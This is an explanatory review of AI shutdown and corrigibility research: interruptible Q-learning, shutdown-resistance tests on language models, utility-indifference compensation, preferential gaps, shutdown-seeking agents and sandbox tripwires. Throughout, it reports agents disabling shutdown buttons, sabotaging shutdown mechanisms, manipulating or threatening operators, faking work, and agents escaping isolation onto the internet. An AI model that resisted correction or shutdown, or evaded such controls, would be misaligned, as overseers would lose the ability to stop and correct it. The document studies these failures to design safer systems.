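A Q-learning agent can learn to resist an operator who moves it in ways that its own actions don't explain. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison trained a Q-learning agent on a small grid where it gained 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person regularly pressed a button that steered the agent away from the rewarding cell. The agent learned to disable the button first.

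One proposed remedy connects the agent to a simulation whenever someone presses the interrupt button. The operator moves the physical robot to safety while the agent continues its task in the simulation and earns the usual reward, so there is no loss of reward for it to learn from.

Returning the agent to reality is harder because the robot may now be far from its task. A copy of the agent therefore guides the robot back without learning, while the original continues in the simulation. The original takes control of the robot again when the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

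| Training condition | Total reward | Disabled the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with the copy walking back | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with an immediate return to reality | 9,758 | No |

The fourth total includes simulated reward, because the physical robot spent 263 steps away from its task. The last condition was safe only in this layout. When the researchers moved the button up by one cell and removed the penalty for being in other cells, the agent with the immediate return always disabled the button, while the agent whose copy walked back still did not.

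The simulation has to match reality in difficulty as well as appearance. If the simulated task gives 12 points per step instead of 10, a 50-step interruption brings an extra 100 points, and the agent has a reason to get itself interrupted. The switch back to reality can also reward interruption. If the simulated agent is in a poor position when the copy reaches the best one, the agent seems to jump to the best position, which raises the value of the poor one. Riedl and Harrison expect the agent to lose more by walking to the button than it gains from this jump, but they have no general proof. Their method also fails if the agent can inspect or change the code that switches it into the simulation.

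### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He can still take over when Bob's car is close behind, but he doesn't dare brake, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

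If Adam instead took the wheel and pulled over whenever Bob's car came too close, Bob's car could provoke this intervention by tailgating and so get a clear road.

Using Q-learning in each car doesn't solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove it with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time. When the first agent chooses 0, they match 10% of the time. If an operator also forces the second agent to choose 1 on 90% of turns, they match only 1% of the time. The first agent sees only its own choices, so it treats its partner's interruptions as part of the environment.

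If every agent can see everyone's actions, Q-learning is again unaffected by interruptions, because each agent learns a separate value for every combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. The alternative is to tell the agents whenever anyone has been interrupted and leave those steps out of the training data.

Leaving data out can itself introduce bias. If operators interrupted only the moves that led to a particular state, the agents would learn that they could never reach that state. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an interruption depends on the agents' situation and actions, not on the outcome of the step.

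### Tests on language models

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa don't cover. Recent experiments have tested whether the finished models accept shutdown, but not how interruptions during training affect them.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding agents. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check whether the request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column covers trials in which the researchers hid an unauthorized request in a file or query result, so stopping was a mistake.

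| Model | Did not comply, could verify | Did not comply, could not verify | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

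Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from doubt about who sent the request. But some models kept working after verifying the request, often giving unfinished work as the reason. Stopping for a hidden request doesn't show that the models were seeking shutdown, since they had nothing to gain from stopping.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers in which three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown.

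*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. These mechanisms are harder for an agent to block, but the agent could still learn to trigger them.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of indifference in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two small language models to have no preference about how long they run. Each model repeatedly chose between short and long tasks, and its reward shrank if it kept choosing the same length. It still received more reward for doing well on tasks of either length.

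The researchers then gave the models a way to make later shutdown more likely, in exchange for a lower score at each run length. Suppose a model has an even chance of a short run worth 4 or a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. It can raise the chance of the long run to 90%, but the runs are then worth only 3 and 9. The average rises to 8.4, so a model that maximizes its average score would do this. A neutral model would not, because it would score lower in a run of either length.

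*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training reduced the average probability of accepting such offers from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, so it had learned something broader than neutrality. All of these offers delayed shutdown, so the test does not show whether either model would give something up to bring it forward.

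## Compensating an agent for being shut down

A Q-learning agent can ignore an interruption because the interruption never enters its updates. It is harder to make an agent that plans ahead ignore interruptions. Such an agent predicts where each action leads, scores the outcomes with a utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected score. If it can foresee that someone may press a shutdown button, it scores that outcome too, and may have a reason to prevent or cause the press.

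Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to choose the utility function so that neither reason exists.

### One button and two utilities

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, a normal utility, U_N, scores the result. If someone does, a shutdown utility, U_S, scores it instead, and rewards the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the combination:

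1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by influencing the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of continuing to 9.

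| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Work to prevent the press | Work to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shutdown worth 4) | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| Bonus of 8 (shutdown worth 12) | 11 | 9.3 | **11.7** |
| Compensation of 6 (shutdown worth 10) | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent resists shutdown when it gets no bonus for it, but seeks shutdown when the bonus is 8. Soares and colleagues warn that if such an agent can't press the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it. The driving agents could discover this kind of provocation by trial and error, but a planner could work it out in advance.

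A compensation of exactly 6 makes the agent indifferent to shutdown only while the other values stay the same. Shutdown with this compensation is worth 10, so the agent resists it again if good luck raises the value of continuing to 20, and seeks it if bad luck lowers that value to 5.

Penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button would leave its reason for doing so in place. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to search for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover, so they prefer to remove the reason.

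### The compensation term

Their solution, adapted from earlier work by Armstrong, recalculates the compensation for each first action *a*:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E means the expected value. If someone presses the button, the agent's total utility is U_S + f(a).

The compensation f is the normal utility the agent could expect after action *a* if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown utility it could expect if someone did. Adding the first term removes the agent's reason to prevent the press, and subtracting the second removes its reason to cause the press.

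In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent leaves the button alone. If it tries to influence the programmers, continuing is worth 9, so f falls to 5 and shutdown is also worth 4 + 5 = 9. The agent therefore loses 1 whether it tries to cause the press or prevent it. If luck changes the value of continuing to 20 or 5, f changes to 16 or 1.

The agent still shuts down when the button is pressed, because its first action has already fixed the compensation f and its final action can only change U_S. Suppose f is 6, and U_S is 4 for shutting down and 0 for refusing. The agent then gets a total of 10 if it shuts down and 6 if it refuses.

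Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up anything, however small, to change the probability of a press. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and is certain that nobody will press it.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button has no reason to maintain it. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that including a stop function for the machines lowers utility by 0.1, and that pressing the button without one would cause an accident with a shutdown utility of −100.

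| | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown utility | Compensation | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because f fully compensates it for the accident. For the same reason, it won't accept any inconvenience to keep its own button working. Soares and colleagues think this is hard to fix, because under requirement 4 the agent must prepare for the button to be pressed, while under requirement 5, read strictly, it must behave as if the button won't be pressed.

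The compensation can also give the agent a new reason to get its button pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent receives that amount as compensation after tails as well, so building the arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

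Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", because the agent acts as though a promise to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. The compensation term was meant to remove the agent's reason for provocation, but it creates another. An agent that can't reach its button could commit to destructive acts after every piece of bad luck, so that the programmers press it.

They suggest that the calculation could instead be based on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. After tails this gives 0, so the arm gains nothing. They leave the details to future work.

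### Other ways to make an agent indifferent

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to any event that changes an agent's later reward. In their example, a robot at a concert entrance gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. Humans check a random 1% of visitors, and the robot gets a reward of −1 for each mistake they find. Later it works at the bar and gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that judges ages as well as it can earns about 0.50 per visitor, while one that gives everybody a wristband earns 0.99.

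One remedy is to base the bar reward on whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. With a shutdown button, the agent's goal would similarly depend on whether the programmers would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default behavior. The agent would gain nothing by influencing whether they actually press it, but actually pressing it would no longer control the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against this method when people need actual control.

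A second remedy is to count only the drinks served to visitors whom a human has checked. The robot can't influence which visitors are checked, so it does best by judging everyone's age honestly.

They also show that an agent will act as if an event were impossible if it receives the same fixed reward whenever the event happens. This works only if the agent can't influence the event, which rules out most shutdown buttons. In the earlier example, a fixed reward of 3 after a press would make the agent prevent the press, and a reward of 12 would make the agent cause it.

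Their closest equivalent to f is a corrective reward, given once when the agent switches from one goal to another. They point out that this reward isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. If the designer subtracts 99% of the 4 in the shutdown example, the compensation is 6.04 and the total value of shutdown is 10.04. The agent then has a slight reason to cause the press, though any real loss from causing it would probably outweigh the 0.04 gain.

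### An agent that can press its own button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests a compensation term in simulations of a car factory. The agent that runs the factory gets 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people press a button to end petrol production, and from then on the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. The simulator gives the agent perfect foresight, so it doesn't have to learn anything.

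Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman first tried changing the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent still lobbied for delay at a reward of 1.5, stopped lobbying at 2, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. A compensation term stopped the lobbying without any such tuning, even when each act of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

Holtman's compensation term is the value of continuing minus the value of the new goal, both calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed. After the coin lands tails, the compensation would already reflect the loss, so the agent would have no reason to build the arm.

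Holtman then let the agent press or disable the button directly in the third step, and varied how doing either affected the number of cars it made in that step.

| Production while tampering, relative to normal | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 99% | Left the button alone |
| 100% | Was indifferent between leaving it alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 101% | Pressed it or disabled it, with no preference between the two |

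Compensation cancels the effect of the press on the agent's reward, but it doesn't stop the agent from causing a press as a side effect of other actions. If skipping a safety precaution raised production by 1% and also alarmed people into pressing the button, an indifferent agent would skip it. The agent wouldn't be trying to provoke the press, but it would have no reason to avoid doing so.

Holtman therefore recommends making tampering difficult. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed messages to keep its original goal, and people would press the button by stopping the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key.

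The simulations also reproduced the neglect that Soares and colleagues predicted. In the last step before the press, the agent stopped production to upgrade a petrol line it would never use again. It also did not give up one car to protect equipment it would need to make electric cars. Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent could no longer achieve a minimum amount under its new goal. The agent then protected the equipment. When it built a second petrol line run by another agent, it also chose one that obeyed stop commands over an equally expensive one that didn't.

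The fix depends on what the new goal measures. The factory's new goal counts only finished cars, so the agent has no reason to add a stop function to a system that makes petrol engines. Holtman still expects advanced agents to want control over the systems they build, because their own plans may change.

Holtman also disputes part of the original pessimism. Soares and colleagues put the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it, so their agent never has to protect it. Holtman's agent can rewrite its own reward function but usually preserves it, including the compensation term, because a successor with different goals would earn less under the current function. The agent will delete the compensation term for a large enough bribe. It refused four extra petrol cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused until the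 offer reached 5,006.

Holtman's proofs that the design works apply only in environments without forces strong enough to corrupt the reward function. They also don't establish requirement 4, which Holtman assumes will be met because the agent has an interest in controlling what it builds. Holtman also mentions a later paper describing an agent that meets every requirement but is still less willing to accept correction than its designers would want.

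### Thornley's three theorems

These designs all assign a number to each outcome. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether agents that only rank outcomes have the same difficulty. The agent has three options: Leave the button alone, Prevent the press or Cause it. Prevent lowers the probability of a press and Cause raises it, but neither changes anything else.

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers to continue will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably choose Cause. The theorem assumes that the agent:

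- ranks two prospects the same way whatever other options it has;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself;
- doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects it ranks equally;
- ranks consistently, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
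- prefers a higher probability of the outcome it prefers.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between continuing and being shut down. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or ranks them equally.

Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the run length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs, the agent can be indifferent about at most 6, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

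In practice, tampering takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button later. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Designers could make the agent less patient, but a very impatient agent isn't very useful.

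To avoid tampering, an agent has to violate at least one of the assumptions. Compensation violates the first, because it makes the value of shutdown depend on what the agent could otherwise have achieved. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but cites the problems that Soares and colleagues found.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or make copies of itself that don't respond to the button. The dislike might also be too weak to deter the agent when it meets an unusually good opportunity.

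Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. For an artificial agent, a request to shut down can also be evidence that continuing is dangerous. In the running example, if the request convinces the agent that continuing has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Shutdown is worth 4, so the agent does better by shutting down even without compensation.

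This works only if the agent treats the request as information about its own goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible goals remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In a similar example from Soares and colleagues, an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Thorstad replies that imperfect goals are common, but that ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe takes a much worse failure, which Thornley's argument doesn't establish.

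### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, which allows an agent to lack a preference between two outcomes without ranking them equally. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers often still can't choose after one of them offers a slightly higher salary. If they had ranked the careers equally, they would have chosen the one with the higher salary.

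In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley recommends training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a long run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. All 36 pairs would then be gaps, and under the First Theorem the agent would have no reason to choose Prevent or Cause. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent weighs how well it does at each run length but ignores how likely each length is. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down.

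Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that could move around small grids, collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The training method lowers the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly, as in Cullen and colleagues' later experiments with language models. The agents learned to choose between run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively in each.

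Two scores measure success. Neutrality depends on the probability p of each run length:

Neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

With two possible run lengths, an agent that chooses each equally often scores 1, and one that chooses them 90% and 10% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

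| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen language model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama language model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two grid agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Their neutrality was far from perfect, since a score of 0.75 with two lengths means that an agent chooses one of them about 79% of the time.

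Cullen and colleagues' test with costly offers is more demanding, and the trained language models still accepted some of those offers. A separate problem is that an agent that chooses run lengths at random will sometimes delay its shutdown if it loses nothing by doing so. This approach, like Holtman's, therefore depends on ensuring that the agent loses something by tampering.

Thorstad argues that neutrality also reduces performance too much. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run 100. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects the most coins possible at each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss is large only when the agent controls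 the run's length and a longer run would bring much more. An ordinary agent also has the most to gain from resisting shutdown in those cases.

### Putting the instruction first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep the robot's preferences complete enough to rank shutdown against its task, but put the human's instruction above everything else. Like Thornley, they treat blocking a shutdown and causing one as separate actions, BLOCK and CAUSE.

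They first derive a version of Thornley's result. If the robot's preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about the task, its total utility is the utility from shutdown plus the utility from the task. In the running example, shutdown adds the same amount of utility whatever the human says. The robot wants to shut down even when told to carry on if that amount is more than 6, and wants to continue even when told to stop if it is less than 6.

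The value of shutdown must therefore depend on the instruction. A bonus of 7 for obeying would be enough in this example, where the robot loses 6 by stopping. It would be too small if continuing were worth 20, because the robot would then lose 16, and any finite bonus is too small for some task. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ranking. The robot first compares how well each action follows the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can justify evading a shutdown.

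The ranking must also cover attempts to influence the instruction. If it covered only the robot's response, the robot could obey perfectly whether told to stop or to carry on. Its task score would then favor carrying on, 10 to 4, giving it a reason to talk the human out of shutting it down. Counting BLOCK and CAUSE as violations removes this incentive only as far as the designers can define them, so Thornley's worry about decoys and misleading arguments applies here too.

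Unlike Thornley's proposal, the work of Benavoli and colleagues concerns incomplete preferences in the human, whose preferences the robot has to learn. People who must choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but that if the human makes errors, the robot must represent its uncertainty about what the human wants.

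They also admit that a preference that reverses depending on the instruction is hard to learn from data. Language models don't reliably prioritize such instructions. In the shutdown experiments they cite, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

Giving obedience absolute priority can also make the robot neglect its task. If it is never completely certain that it will obey, it will put any step that makes obedience slightly more likely ahead of the whole task. Soares and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with agents that must preserve their shutdown behavior above all else, which could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that they can still shut down.

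## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose an agent whose one final goal is to shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them once the agent has done useful work. If the agent becomes capable enough to get past the obstacles unaided, it shuts itself down.

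Martin and colleagues had suggested a similar tripwire, using negative rewards to make death attractive. They pointed out that an ordinary tripwire requires someone to specify exactly what the agent must not do, and a clever agent may find a way around the rule. An agent that gains by shutting down has no reason to avoid triggering the tripwire.

### Why shutdown might be a safe goal

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. For example, designers could define it as the agent's computing use falling below a threshold. The same goal would also work for any job, because designers would change only the task the agent must do to be shut down.

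Shutdown also limits what an agent does after it succeeds. An agent told to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it always gains a little by recounting them or making more. An agent whose goal is to be shut down can't keep acting once it has shut down, but it could still go to extremes beforehand to make sure that it succeeds.

The obstacles can also reveal dangerous abilities. Designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button behind a cryptographic code, and those worried about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website. An agent that acquires either ability would use it to shut itself down.

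It is difficult to choose how hard the obstacles to shutdown should be. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that shuts itself down at once is fairly safe but not very useful. If the obstacles are too hard, the agent may become dangerous before it can get past them.

### Conitzer's two designs

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) compares the goal of being shut down to a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, and describes two ways to get work out of an agent with that goal. Designers can make shutdown its first goal and useful work its second, or give it only the goal of shutdown and promise to shut it down in return for work. Goldstein and Robinson mainly consider the second approach.

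| Design | Weak agent, which can't reach the button | Strong agent, which can |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown first, work second | Gives up on shutdown and works | Presses the button without working |
| Shutdown as payment | Works to earn its shutdown | Presses the button without working |

Conitzer suggests separating weak agents from strong ones by placing the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so an agent with any worrying ability can escape it. A simple, reliable shutdown button lies just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it.

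The inner sandbox needs a separate exit for each dangerous ability. One exit could open after a single visit to a certain public website, which would catch an agent that had gained free access to the web. Another could open when the agent solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. This could catch an agent that was learning to manipulate its operators, as long as the puzzles are easier than the manipulation.

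The two designs give a weak agent different incentives. If work is its second goal, it has a reason to work well and can keep working indefinitely, but working never brings shutdown closer, so it may waste time looking for another way to reach shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and a day's work is worth 1. If a day of trying to reach shutdown has a 2% chance of success, trying is worth 2, so the agent keeps trying. Once it has failed the puzzles and the chance has dropped to 0.5%, trying is worth 0.5, so the agent works instead.

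Conitzer thinks designers can make agents give up quickly in this way, although a current language model might not. This approach would not work if shutdown had absolute priority, because even a tiny chance of escape would then outweigh any amount of work.

If shutdown is the reward for work, the agent's only reason to work is to be shut down. It gains nothing by doing more than it takes to satisfy whoever decides whether to shut it down, and it does better to fake the work if faking is easier.

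### Causing harm to get switched off

A weak agent may also find it easier to make people switch it off than to do the work. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent that is asked for cute pictures of animals and produces disturbing ones to get shut down. A more capable agent might threaten people or hurt them. The risk of shutdown gives most agents a reason not to make threats, but it gives no such reason to an agent whose goal is to be shut down.

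An agent whose goal is to be shut down has the same incentive to provoke intervention as the car that swerved to bring in an expert, but here the designers made the intervention valuable on purpose. They can't remove the value of shutdown without abandoning the scheme, so they have to make causing harm a worse way for the agent to get shut down than doing its work.

An agent that stays off after shutdown can benefit from it only once, whereas the bird in Road Runner could die thousands of times and benefit each time. This limits how often the agent can provoke people, but not how much harm it does that one time.

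Suppose an agent values immediate shutdown at 100, and each day of waiting reduces the remaining value by a tenth. Earning shutdown through honest work takes five days, so it would be worth about 59, while alarming people into switching the agent off tomorrow would be worth 90.

Goldstein and Robinson's remedy is a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce a misbehaving agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, but wait some time before switching it off completely. If this takes ten days, causing alarm is worth only 35, so the agent does better by working.

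A delay does little to deter a patient agent, though. If each day of waiting reduces the value of shutdown by only a tenth of a percent, a shutdown worth 100 today is still worth about 99 in ten days. If the agent believes there is a 95% chance that people will keep their promise to shut it down after five days of work, working is worth about 94.5. The agent therefore does better by causing alarm if that is certain to get it shut down after ten days. To deter it, people would have to make its shutdown uncertain or delay it for much longer, which means keeping a dangerous agent partly running. They would also have to refuse to shut it down sooner even if it had set up some continuing harm that would stop only when it was fully off.

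Goldstein and Robinson also argue that this kind of failure is safe, because the agent ends up switched off and its designers can improve the next version. That is plausible if the agent only produces ugly pictures, but it will stop there only if ugly pictures are enough to get it switched off. If people switch it off at once, it does no useful work, and if they refuse, it has a reason to do something worse.

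Goldstein and Robinson recognize that the agent could be either unsafe or useless. They reply that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design suitable obstacles. They expect too much of critics, because people relying on a safety measure need evidence that it works.

They also suggest using these agents only during development, to test the process before building agents with other goals for the public. Users would then not have to deal with agents that misbehave to get switched off, but the released agents would have no tripwire.

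### Restricting the route

Conitzer would give the agent the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down, quickly and with little effect on the rest of the world. Its instructions would also forbid breaking out of the outer sandbox to do this. Pressing the button without shutting down wouldn't count, and neither would shutting down by blowing up the world. Conitzer acknowledges that "little effect" is hard to specify precisely, and hopes that research on limiting side effects will help.

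Crude provocation takes little ability, so the puzzles and the website can't prevent it. An agent that fails every puzzle about other people's thoughts can still insult users until someone switches it off. Only the restriction on the route removes the reward for provocation, and only if shutdown by other people doesn't count toward the agent's goal.

But if only the agent's own press of the button counts, the agent loses 100 when people switch it off first. It then has a reason to resist them, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Giving some value to shutdown by other people would reduce the resistance but bring back some of the reward for provoking them. The designers would again have to balance two values, as with the compensation term that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown.

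Goldstein and Robinson's example of the locked button suggests another form of reward, in which people give the agent access to its button after it has done the work. They could refuse access to an agent that misbehaved and cut its power instead. A weak agent could do little about this, and a strong one should already have pressed the button. The dangerous case is an agent that can resist people but can't yet get out of the inner sandbox, so safety depends on how well the designers have built the exits.

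### Whether the promise is credible

An agent can't complain about a broken promise if keeping the promise would have ended its existence. Its owners also have a reason to break the promise, because an agent that has just done good work is worth continuing to run. If the impatient agent in the example sees only a 50% chance that its owners will keep the promise, five days of work are worth 30 to it, which is less than the 35 it would get by misbehaving and waiting for the slow shutdown.

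An agent that wants to be shut down might also refuse to work in exchange for shutdown. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, an online proposal named after a cartoon creature that exists to complete one task and then vanish, mentions that such an agent may treat the offer as a threat. If agents like it never accepted the offer, nobody would gain by creating them, and such an agent might prefer never being created to being shut down. The proposal also raises the moral concern that a conscious agent might suffer from wanting not to exist.

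The value of the promise also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown may first set up defenses to protect itself while it is off. An agent seeking a permanent shutdown has a reason to stop people from restarting it, perhaps by disabling them before it presses the button.

Their answer is that attacking people is riskier than pressing the button. If pressing it gives a 95% chance of staying off for good, an attack is the better plan only if its chance of success is higher than that. Most agents wouldn't have such a high chance, but a sufficiently powerful one might. The answer therefore works only if the agent can reach the button before it becomes that powerful.

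### Copies and successors

A software agent can shut down on one computer and continue on another. If its designers defined shutdown as low computing use on its original machine, it could meet the definition by moving. Goldstein and Robinson also describe the opposite danger, that an agent that regarded all its copies and similar systems as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

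The agent might also build a successor to ensure its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to do so carefully, because it would face the same problem as human designers and could solve it by giving the successor a shutdown goal too. But the agent only needs a successor that doesn't interfere with the agent's shutdown. It has no reason of its own to care what the successor does to people afterward.

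Conitzer adds that an agent might delay its own shutdown to help similar agents shut down. It could reason that if it chooses to help them, they are probably choosing to help it too.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. These agents didn't have the goal of being shut down, so the incident doesn't test the proposal. But it shows that a safety valve may have to stop hundreds of cooperating agents, and one agent that switches itself off leaves the others running.

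### Whether training would produce the goal

Neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer reports an experiment. Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an agent in an environment with a shutdown button and giving it a large reward whenever it presses the button. The reward can take effect even after the agent shuts down, because the training program can adjust the agent while it isn't running.

Such an agent might learn a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button, and then disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing the button. Since training restarts it after every shutdown, it might also learn to shut down as many times as possible.

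Rewarding progress toward shutdown could teach the agent to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can happen when a reward function rewards steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose shutdown earns 10, each step spent beside the button earns 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying beside the button forever is worth 20, twice as much as pressing it immediately, so the agent never presses it.

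Marklund and colleagues prove, for a simple three-state environment, that even a small amount of misplaced credit can lead to the worst possible behavior. This can happen when an agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily stay at a step along the way. Shutdown fits this description well, because an agent can reach it only once. They also cite an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that was supposed to fetch a key but stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely, because its learned reward gave credit for getting close.

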